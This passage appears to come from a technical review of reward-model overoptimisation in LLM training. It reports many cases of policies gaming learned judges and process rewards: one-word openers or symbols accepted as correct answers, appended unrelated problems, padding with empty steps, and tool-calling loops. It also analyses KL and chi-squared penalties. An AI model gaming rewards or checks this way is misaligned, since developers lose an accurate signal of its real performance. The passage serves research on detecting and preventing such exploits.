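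This judge would have passed ordinary tests. On 500 answers from another model, its agreement with human markers was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a public test for such judges. Yet it accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer to 90.9% of the problems from AIME, an advanced mathematics competition. The agreement test used a model's attempts at the problems, which rarely consist of only an opener.

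After the exploit appeared in training, Zhao and colleagues ran static tests of ten openers and symbols on other judges. On at least one dataset, GPT-4o accepted one of them 53.6% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time. They then trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong. The smaller of these judges accepted the ten strings only 0.1% of the time on average. This is good evidence that it resists openers of that kind, but a different exploit might still emerge in a new training run.

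*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, not the Huang group that analysed best-of-n) reports a flaw found by checking the reward during training. Fixed rules first checked each answer. Such rules almost never accept a wrong answer but reject some correct ones in unusual formats, so a model then judged the answers they had rejected. After fine-tuning for this task, one 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 62% of the correct answers the rules had missed, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

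After about 450 iterations of GRPO with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward surged. At each checkpoint, the researchers also had GPT-4o mark the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions. Those marks showed no such surge and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. Before fine-tuning, the judge was less accurate, but the run that used it showed no such gap between reward and GPT-4o's marks. At its best checkpoint, the policy from that run averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, against 55.6% for the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge. A developer who stopped both runs at iteration 400 would have seen little difference in robustness between the two judges.

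Training also left some flaws unexploited. When Huang and colleagues gave the judges deliberately bad answers, the judge without fine-tuning accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish, although training had exploited neither. They suggest that their policy was too weak to use these flaws. A simpler explanation may be that the policy solved about half its problems, so a string accepted a quarter of the time would receive less reward on average than a real attempt, and training would make it rarer on many prompts. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the empty symbols and only 10.6% of the gibberish, but these figures average over several strings of each kind, and one string may have been accepted far more often.

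The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers added the question to the prompt for the fine-tuned judges. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out cut their 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance of the ten strings on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero.

Another judge, xVerify, did well in both the static test and training. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and it accepted at most 1.1% of the bad answers in any of the six main categories. When Huang and colleagues trained against it, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. A static test can therefore give useful warning if it includes the relevant kinds of bad answer. Huang and colleagues knew to include symbols and gibberish because an earlier training run had produced them.

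### ScalePRM's collapses

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes three judges that work without a reference answer. One gives only a final verdict, another marks each step of a solution before its verdict, and a third also explains each mark. ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions, tests whether a judge can find the first mistake. The step-marking judge scored 67.5 on it and the explaining judge 65.7, both above GPT-4o's 61.9.

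All three judges failed when first used as rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training reward for the two step-marking versions reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on separate mathematics tests fell to nearly zero. The verdict-only judge seemed sound until about step 400 and then collapsed too. The reward curves alone looked like success, and only the separate tests exposed the failure. The policy's responses revealed the cause. After attempting the problem, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge gave its verdict on that one.

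ProcessBench measures whether a judge can find a mistake in a solution to the problem at hand, so a high score is weak evidence of how the judge will score a response that changes the problem. Rahman and colleagues repaired the reward without changing the judges' weights, by giving zero reward to any response that had more than one final answer or continued after the final answer. With this rule, a policy trained with the explaining judge averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% for a policy trained with the true answers. The policy trained with the step-marking judge averaged 44.1%, although that judge had the higher ProcessBench score.

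Other rewards in the same study failed differently. When part of the reward depended on the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple arithmetic into more and more steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. The researchers also tried rewarding agreement among 16 solutions to the same problem, without a judge. This worked as well as the true-answer reward at first, but performance collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy had begun to give the same wrong answer every time.

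## What each optimiser reads from the reward model

Optimisers differ in how they use the scores as well as in which responses they can reach. Best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates, while reinforcement learning also uses the differences between their scores. DPO, when a reward model labels its pairs, uses only which response in each pair scores higher. Two reward models can therefore give the same results under one optimiser and very different results under another.

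### One ranking, two sets of scores

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and two reward models rank them in the same order. Model 1 spaces its scores evenly, while Model 2 scores response A far above the other three, which are almost tied. The table gives each response's GRPO advantage under both models, and its probability under the tilted policy if the four responses start out equally likely and β is 1.

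| Response | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Advantage, model 1 | Advantage, model 2 | Tilted policy, model 1 | Tilted policy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | +1.34 | +1.73 | 64% | 86% |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | +0.45 | −0.50 | 24% | 5% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.58 | 9% | 5% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.34 | −0.66 | 3% | 4% |

Best-of-4 returns A with either model. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as doubling them or taking their exponentials, leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged. The softened and pessimistic versions of best-of-n don't have this property because they weight candidates by the size of their scores.

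Under reinforcement learning, B has a positive advantage with model 1 and a negative one with model 2. If A is an exploit and B is the best honest answer, best-of-n returns the exploit with either model. Reinforcement learning with model 2 also pushes the policy away from the honest answer, which ends up with a probability of 5% instead of 24%.

A developer who builds DPO pairs from the highest and lowest scorers gets the same pair, A over D, from both models, and so the same training loss. DPO treats a lead of 3 the same as a lead of 0.01. A near tie that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore counts as much as a correct ranking with a wide margin, unless the developer discards pairs with small leads.

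*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that DPO is unaffected by any order-preserving change to the rewards if it pairs the best and worst candidates in each group. GRPO's advantages stay the same only if the change multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number, adds a constant, or does both. The researchers trained a small language model to play a customer and provoke rule violations by a flight-booking assistant, using the same reward for both algorithms. They then recalibrated the reward, partly by giving less credit for repeated violations. This raised the number of violations GRPO found during training by 63%, but changed DPO's results less, because the best and worst candidates in each group often stayed the same. The 63% is approximate because it comes from individual checkpoints, not repeated training runs.

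### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Like best-of-n, accuracy on held-out comparisons depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this makes it an incomplete guide to reinforcement learning. They define the reward variance for a prompt x and a policy π as

Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )² ]

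where the average E runs over the responses y that π gives to x, and r̄(x) is their mean score. The variance is also half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because only responses that the policy is likely to write contribute much to it.

A plain policy-gradient update changes the policy according to how far each sampled response scores above or below the mean. If all the likely responses score about the same, the update is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

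V^(−1/3)

where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound covers the gold reward as well as the proxy. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove it, since the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The researchers rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

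Their second theorem compares two extreme reward models. The first is perfectly accurate but gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, so raising the gold reward by the chosen amount can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one excellent response far above all others. With this model, the same increase takes time at most on the order of 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting policy writes that response. The gold reward can therefore rise much faster with the inaccurate model.

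The theorem shows that some accurate reward models train a policy slowly, but it doesn't imply that accurate models usually do. According to Razin and colleagues, at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy well and others badly. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, very small update steps and a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every response. Real language models share parameters across responses, and their gradients are estimated from samples.

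For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it gives the highest score to the best response in any set of candidates. The distances between the scores don't affect which response is selected.

Flat scores can also limit how far training moves the policy. If model 1 in the example above divided all its scores by 100, best-of-n would still return A every time. With β at 1, however, the tilted policy would give A a probability of only 25.4%, up from 25% at the start. Even unlimited training would leave the policy almost unchanged unless the developer also reduced β.

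To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The gold reward was ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons between responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that none would have higher variance just because its scores were larger numbers.

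| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
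| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then ran six epochs of RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm that subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

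These correlations come from only a few reward models. One of them, the compressed gold reward, combines perfect accuracy with very low variance by design, which helps make accuracy look harmful. The proxies' early lead over the gold reward was also temporary, since with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. At the same level of gold reward, policies trained on more accurate reward models had typically moved less from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. High variance therefore made training faster, but accuracy still affected how far the developer could safely train the policy.

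### A flat signal and a misleading one

A reward model can fail because its scores are too flat or because they reward the wrong responses. Under plain policy gradient, training on a flat model barely changes the proxy or gold reward, while training on a misleading one causes overoptimisation. The remedy depends on the problem, because spreading the scores further apart can speed up learning from a flat but accurate model, but leads to faster overoptimisation with a misleading one.

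Razin and colleagues saw the second failure when they compared four public reward models on policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, scoring 65.4 on the RewardBench benchmark against 90.9 for the best of the four, and the large rise in proxy reward did not bring a higher gold reward. The most accurate reward model didn't always produce the highest gold reward either, and the one that did varied with the starting policy.

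Their third theorem shows how the best reward model for training can depend on the policy. Suppose Y and Z are equally excellent responses, and one reward model gives a high score only to Y while another gives a high score only to Z. A policy that sometimes writes Y but almost never Z learns quickly from the first model and extremely slowly from the second. The result is reversed for a policy that sometimes writes Z but almost never Y, even if both policies start with the same expected gold reward.

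Uniformly flat scores probably harm GRPO less than RLOO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores. But the division also enlarges meaningless differences. If four equally good responses score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 because of small errors, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, just as one correct answer and three wrong ones would under a perfect 0-or-1 reward. This can mislead training if the errors reflect a consistent bias, such as slightly higher scores for longer answers. Random errors would tend to cancel over many groups.

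### Alike under best-of-n, different under PPO

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models whose results barely differed under best-of-n but differed more under PPO. The "variance" in the title refers to a reward model's uncertainty about a single response, whereas reward variance as used above is the spread of scores across many responses. The researchers trained several reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 8,000 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair.

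Two of the models used the Bradley-Terry loss, one trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response and the other on the majority vote. The choice of label affects the gap between the scores. If three of five annotators prefer response A, the loss with the share as the label is lowest when A's score exceeds the other response's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the majority vote as the label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as this gap grows. Fang and colleagues found that majority labels did produce larger gaps.

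A third model, the Gaussian one, predicts both a mean score r and a standard deviation s for each response. It computes the probability of preferring A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the scores. The researchers' own method fixes the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. The two probabilities of passing give two equations for the two unknowns, r and s.

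The researchers tested the reward models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, as the gold reward. For best-of-n, they drew up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. For PPO, they trained the policy on 20,000 samples for one epoch with a KL coefficient of 0.02, then evaluated it on the same 500 prompts. The two Bradley-Terry models and the Gaussian model performed similarly under best-of-n. Under PPO, the majority-vote model and the Gaussian model quickly degraded, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

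The scale of the scores may explain much of this. It doesn't affect best-of-n, but it does affect PPO with a fixed KL coefficient. If one reward model's scores are ten times as far apart as another's, the same penalty is effectively ten times weaker. Training on majority labels encourages large score gaps on disputed pairs, and the Gaussian model's scale is arbitrary. Unless the experimenters rescaled the scores before training, PPO may have optimised harder against the two models that degraded than against the third. Best-of-64 is also a fairly mild test, and PPO may have moved the policy much further. A good best-of-n result did not carry over to this PPO set-up, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference would remain at equal optimisation strength.

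Two accuracy benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, ranked the three reward models differently. The model that held up best under PPO had the lowest accuracy on RewardBench, at 71.7%, against 75.9% for the majority-vote model and 73.2% for the Gaussian one. On PPE-P it had the highest, at 59.3%, against 57.1% and 57.7%. A developer choosing by RewardBench would have picked the majority-vote model, one of the two that degraded.

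The versions with threshold labels did better than all three under best-of-n and stayed stable under PPO. Besides knowing the scale, they had the advantage of extra labels from a separate reward model or from large language models. The separate reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, so the new models may also have learned some of its judgements about quality. Fang and colleagues also tried selecting by a low quantile of each predicted distribution instead of its mean. The 25th percentile, for instance, is r − 0.67s. Lower quantiles gave better gold scores under best-of-n. This can help selection because it lowers the scores of more uncertain responses by larger amounts, which can change the ranking.

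### Ranking a solution and paying for its steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a developer has to choose how to combine the scores. Best-of-n commonly ranks finished solutions by their lowest-scoring step, while standard reinforcement learning adds up the step rewards. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, but it raises the sum whenever the step's score is positive. Padding a solution with extra steps can therefore increase its reward in training, even when the same step scores would discourage padding in best-of-n.

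Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented the problem early. (This is a different group from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied scaling laws.) They described learned reward models as strong at choosing among finished solutions, and asked whether these models would also help in training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. Every run rewarded correct final answers. Some runs added scores from a process reward model, and others added scores from an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the whole solution is correct. The table gives accuracy on MATH when the policy always chooses its most likely next token.

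| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers + outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Correct answers + process reward model, after epoch 1 | 11.16% |
| Correct answers + process reward model with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers + process reward model with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers + process reward model with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

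The outcome model made no difference, probably because training already had access to the true answers. The process model more than halved the starting policy's accuracy within one epoch, because the policy learned to add many short, empty steps. In one example, about the tenth term of a number sequence, five sensible steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The response then continued with steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The process model was right to score these steps low, but the scores were still positive, and the total reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 points in these experiments, so 39 empty steps at 0.13 each added more reward than solving the problem.

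Normalising the step scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy fell from 29.66% after the second epoch to 12.36% after the fifth. Clip and Delta work better because they limit how much adding steps can increase a response's reward.

**Clip** replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Steps that score at least η get 0, and steps that score less get a negative value. With η at 0.5, the five sensible steps in the example get 0, and three empty steps scoring 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13 bring the total down to −1.05. Without clipping, the empty steps would have raised the total from 4.78 to 5.23.

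**Delta** gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. In a solution with K steps, the sum is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r₍K−2₎ − r₍K−1₎) + r₍K−1₎ = r₁

All the later scores cancel, so the total is 0.98 with or without the empty steps. The quality of the middle steps still matters, because training judges each step by the sum of rewards from that step onwards, and for every step except the last, that sum equals the step's own score.

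In this experiment, the two repairs together removed a large harm, but the repaired process reward model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to summing step rewards. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual steps as right or wrong, and used it for both selection and training. Using it to choose among 1,024 answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model raised accuracy from 83.9% to 91.6% on GSM8K and from 42.4% to 62.6% on MATH, compared with 89.7% and 57.4% for taking the most common answer. When they used the same kind of step scores in reinforcement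 learning and summed them in the standard way, training collapsed at the start.

One response from training illustrates the cause. It began with three steps that planned the solution, followed by six that carried it out and contained mistakes. The reward model gave the planning steps high scores and the mistaken steps negative ones. Training on the sum of these rewards made the policy more likely to produce the planning steps and less likely to produce the mistaken ones. The policy learned to do both by planning and then never attempting the solution.

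The proposed alternative scores a solution in training by its worst step, as best-of-n does. It multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so that low scores count most. As the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. Every step up to and including the worst one is then credited with that reward, and later steps get nothing. For the response with the planning steps, this rule made every step less likely, and the first mistake most of all. Policies trained this way matched those rewarded for correct answers in about 30% as many training steps. In the best run from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also used true answers for a tenth of the reward signal, accuracy averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

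Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, but it can favour solutions with very few steps. Adding a step can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged, so a long solution is more likely to score badly than a response with one acceptable step. Cheng and colleagues observed responses with only one step or none, and changed their advantage calculation to prevent the one-step case. Training could also collapse within five updates when the check on final answers accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

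When step scores are averaged, a policy can raise the score of a flawed solution by splitting the easy work into more steps. If one step scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.8 with five steps and 0.95 with twenty. This may be why solutions grew longer when Rahman and colleagues rewarded the share of steps marked correct. With another method, which divided the step rewards by the number of steps, their policy collapsed to single-step solutions unless they added a penalty to prevent it.

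The weight on process rewards can matter as much as the way they are combined. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes GRPO training of an agent that edits videos with software tools. The agent received process rewards for inspecting the footage and checking its work. When the weight on these rewards was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished task declined. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. The researchers mitigated the problem by reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. With this change, the average score on the first three task types was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the final outcome alone. As in the PPO experiments on mathematics, process rewards gave only a small advantage once the exploit was addressed.

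## Measuring how hard a reward model has been optimised

Fang and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO but did not establish whether PPO had simply optimised harder. Checking this requires a measure of optimisation strength that applies to both methods, and researchers usually use the KL divergence from the reference policy. They can calculate it from n for best-of-n, and estimate it for a trained policy by sampling responses from that policy and comparing their log-probabilities under the trained and reference policies.

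### Two curves in the same unit

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO against the proxy reward models they had used for best-of-n. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward gained followed a different curve:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b have different values for the two optimisers. In both formulas, a sets how fast the gold reward rises and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

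After the peak, the gain declines more gradually under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. Since KL divergence is d², losing the whole gain takes about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as log n, whereas that of PPO without a penalty grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. Both the improvement and the later damage therefore occur at a higher KL with PPO. A developer who saw best-of-n peak at 6 nats and stopped PPO at 6 nats would probably stop too early. Many PPO runs may have no practical best-of-n equivalent, since matching 30 nats would take about 3 × 10¹³ samples per prompt.

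Some of the KL that accumulates during training has no effect on quality. A change of wording that leaves both rewards the same still increases the policy's KL from its starting point, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues found that KL gave consistent trends within one optimisation method, but they advise against using it to compare methods.

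Proxy reward was a better common measure, because the curves of gold reward against proxy reward looked much more alike for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. However, the scale of the proxy reward is specific to one reward model, and an average rise of 1 point could mean that every response gained 1 point or that one response in a hundred gained 100.

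In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding the penalty was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Even for PPO alone, the same KL divergence can represent different amounts of overoptimisation. Suppose a developer collects fresh comparisons and retrains the reward model at regular intervals, so that the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the formula predicts a final gold reward b · d · log k higher than without retraining. The policy still moves d in total, but only d/k against each reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

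### How a small KL divergence can hide an exploit

Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit with probability 10⁻¹², and training moves 1% of the policy's probability onto it, taking it evenly from all other responses. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.22 nats

This is only slightly more than the 0.19 nats for choosing the better of two samples. The table compares it with best-of-16.

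| | Best-of-16 | 1% moved onto the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.84 | 0.22 |
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Probability of the exploit | at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1% |

Measured by KL, best-of-16 applies more than eight times as much optimisation as training the policy did. Yet best-of-16 returns the exploit at most once in about 60 billion prompts, while the trained policy produces it once in a hundred responses.

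KL does not capture the difference because it weights the logarithm of each density ratio by the response's new probability. An exploit that appears in 1% of responses gets a weight of 1%, and the logarithm of a ratio of ten billion is only 23, so the exploit adds about 0.23 nats to the KL. If the exploit had started out a million times rarer, moving 1% of the probability onto it would have added only another 0.14 nats.

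A KL penalty therefore does little to discourage this move. If the exploit scores s points above the policy's average, the move raises the expected reward by 0.01s and the penalty by 0.22β. The gain exceeds the added penalty whenever s is greater than 22β, which is 1.1 points when β is 0.05.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If some rare responses have enormous scores, a policy can gain even more proxy reward for the same KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the policy can then raise its expected proxy reward without limit while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

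The result depends on whether the scores are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

The proof raises the total probability of all responses scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add about c or more to the expected reward. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. For an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence stays near a constant. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10, first with p = e^(−t) and then with p = 1/t³.

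| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | KL, exponential tail (nats) | KL, power-law tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.67 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.94 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.00 | 0.0003 |

With a power-law tail, the policy gets the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence by exploiting the reward model very rarely and very severely. At the last threshold, 99.999% of its responses follow the same distribution as before. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small change can't improve it much, so the proxy reward rises sharply while the gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

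The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary KL-penalised training would increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve true quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. They argue informally that a policy trained this way could keep raising its proxy reward by making its exploits more severe, and could offset the added KL divergence by giving up quality elsewhere.

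The theorem concerns the expected raw score, but GRPO caps the advantage of any one response, so heavy tails are probably less dangerous under GRPO than under an algorithm that uses raw scores. An upper limit on the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, although a limit set too low would hide real differences in quality.

Selection is also vulnerable to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues analyse a procedure that accepts only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns expected quality to the reference policy's average, because almost every accepted response passes on account of its error. But if the error is independent and very light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

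Independence between a reward model's errors and true quality is a strong assumption, and assuming only that the errors are unbiased is not enough. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact except on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where it makes unbiased, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Although neither distribution is heavy-tailed, nearly all the responses accepted at a very high threshold come from that middle band, because an error large enough to pass the threshold is far more common than a response good enough to pass it.

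#### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

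They also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and, by these scores, raise the average reward by only about 0.019. Limiting KL therefore protects well against strings this improbable, at least when they score only moderately well. The exploit in the earlier example was also rare, with a probability of 10⁻¹², but a policy might plausibly write text of that kind.

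These measurements don't rule out rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include a response that occurs once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They also measure the score rather than its error, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on true quality, so features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. If they are right, a developer can use the shape of the tail to judge whether KL could fail catastrophically, but an ordinary decline in quality can happen with any tail.

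### Chi-squared penalties

An alternative to KL is the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average density ratio over the new policy's responses, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio instead. χ² is 7.3 for best-of-16 and about 100 million for the policy that moves 1% of its probability onto the exploit. In the power-law example, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 as the exploits become rarer and more severe, while χ² rises from 10,000 to 100 million.

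Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this measure to the gold reward. They assume only that the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r, above zero, on the reference policy's responses. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The standardised proxy reward equals r times the gold reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to the new one can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. The error can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the gold reward.

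For a reward model with r = 0.9 and normally distributed scores, best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations. The error can account for at most 1.17 of this, so the gold reward must rise by at least 0.66. At n = 64, the proxy gain is 2.34 but the limit on the error is 2.44, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement. Best-of-64 may still improve the gold reward, since the bound covers the worst case. For the policy with the exploit, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 4,400 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

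The bound suggests training the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty is weaker when the proxy correlates better with the gold reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, in which a policy is reward hacking only if its gold reward falls below the reference policy's. By this definition, a policy whose gold reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the reference policy's is not reward hacking.

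The measured advantage of χ² over KL was small for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the gold reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best penalty strength for each, the median score over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². This gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27, compared with 0.07 for χ². Either penalty prevented the collapse, but choosing the best strength required the gold reward, which a developer normally wouldn't have.

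In tasks with many steps, which differences between policies the researchers measured mattered more than whether they used KL or χ². In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can differ only slightly from the reference policy in each dose and still bring patients to very different glucose levels over time. Penalising differences between individual actions gave a gold reward of about −74 with either KL or χ², no better than the reference policy's −72.6. Penalising differences in the situations the policies encountered and the actions they took there gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with χ².

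The two ways of measuring give the same result for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt. They can give different results for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation, so it is hard to interpret a KL figure for such an agent without knowing which distributions were compared.

### One scaling law for selection and tilting

Some evidence points the other way, towards a limit that depends on the reward model's training data and not on the optimiser. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If K is the limit on the KL divergence, then no policy can achieve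 more than

gold gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

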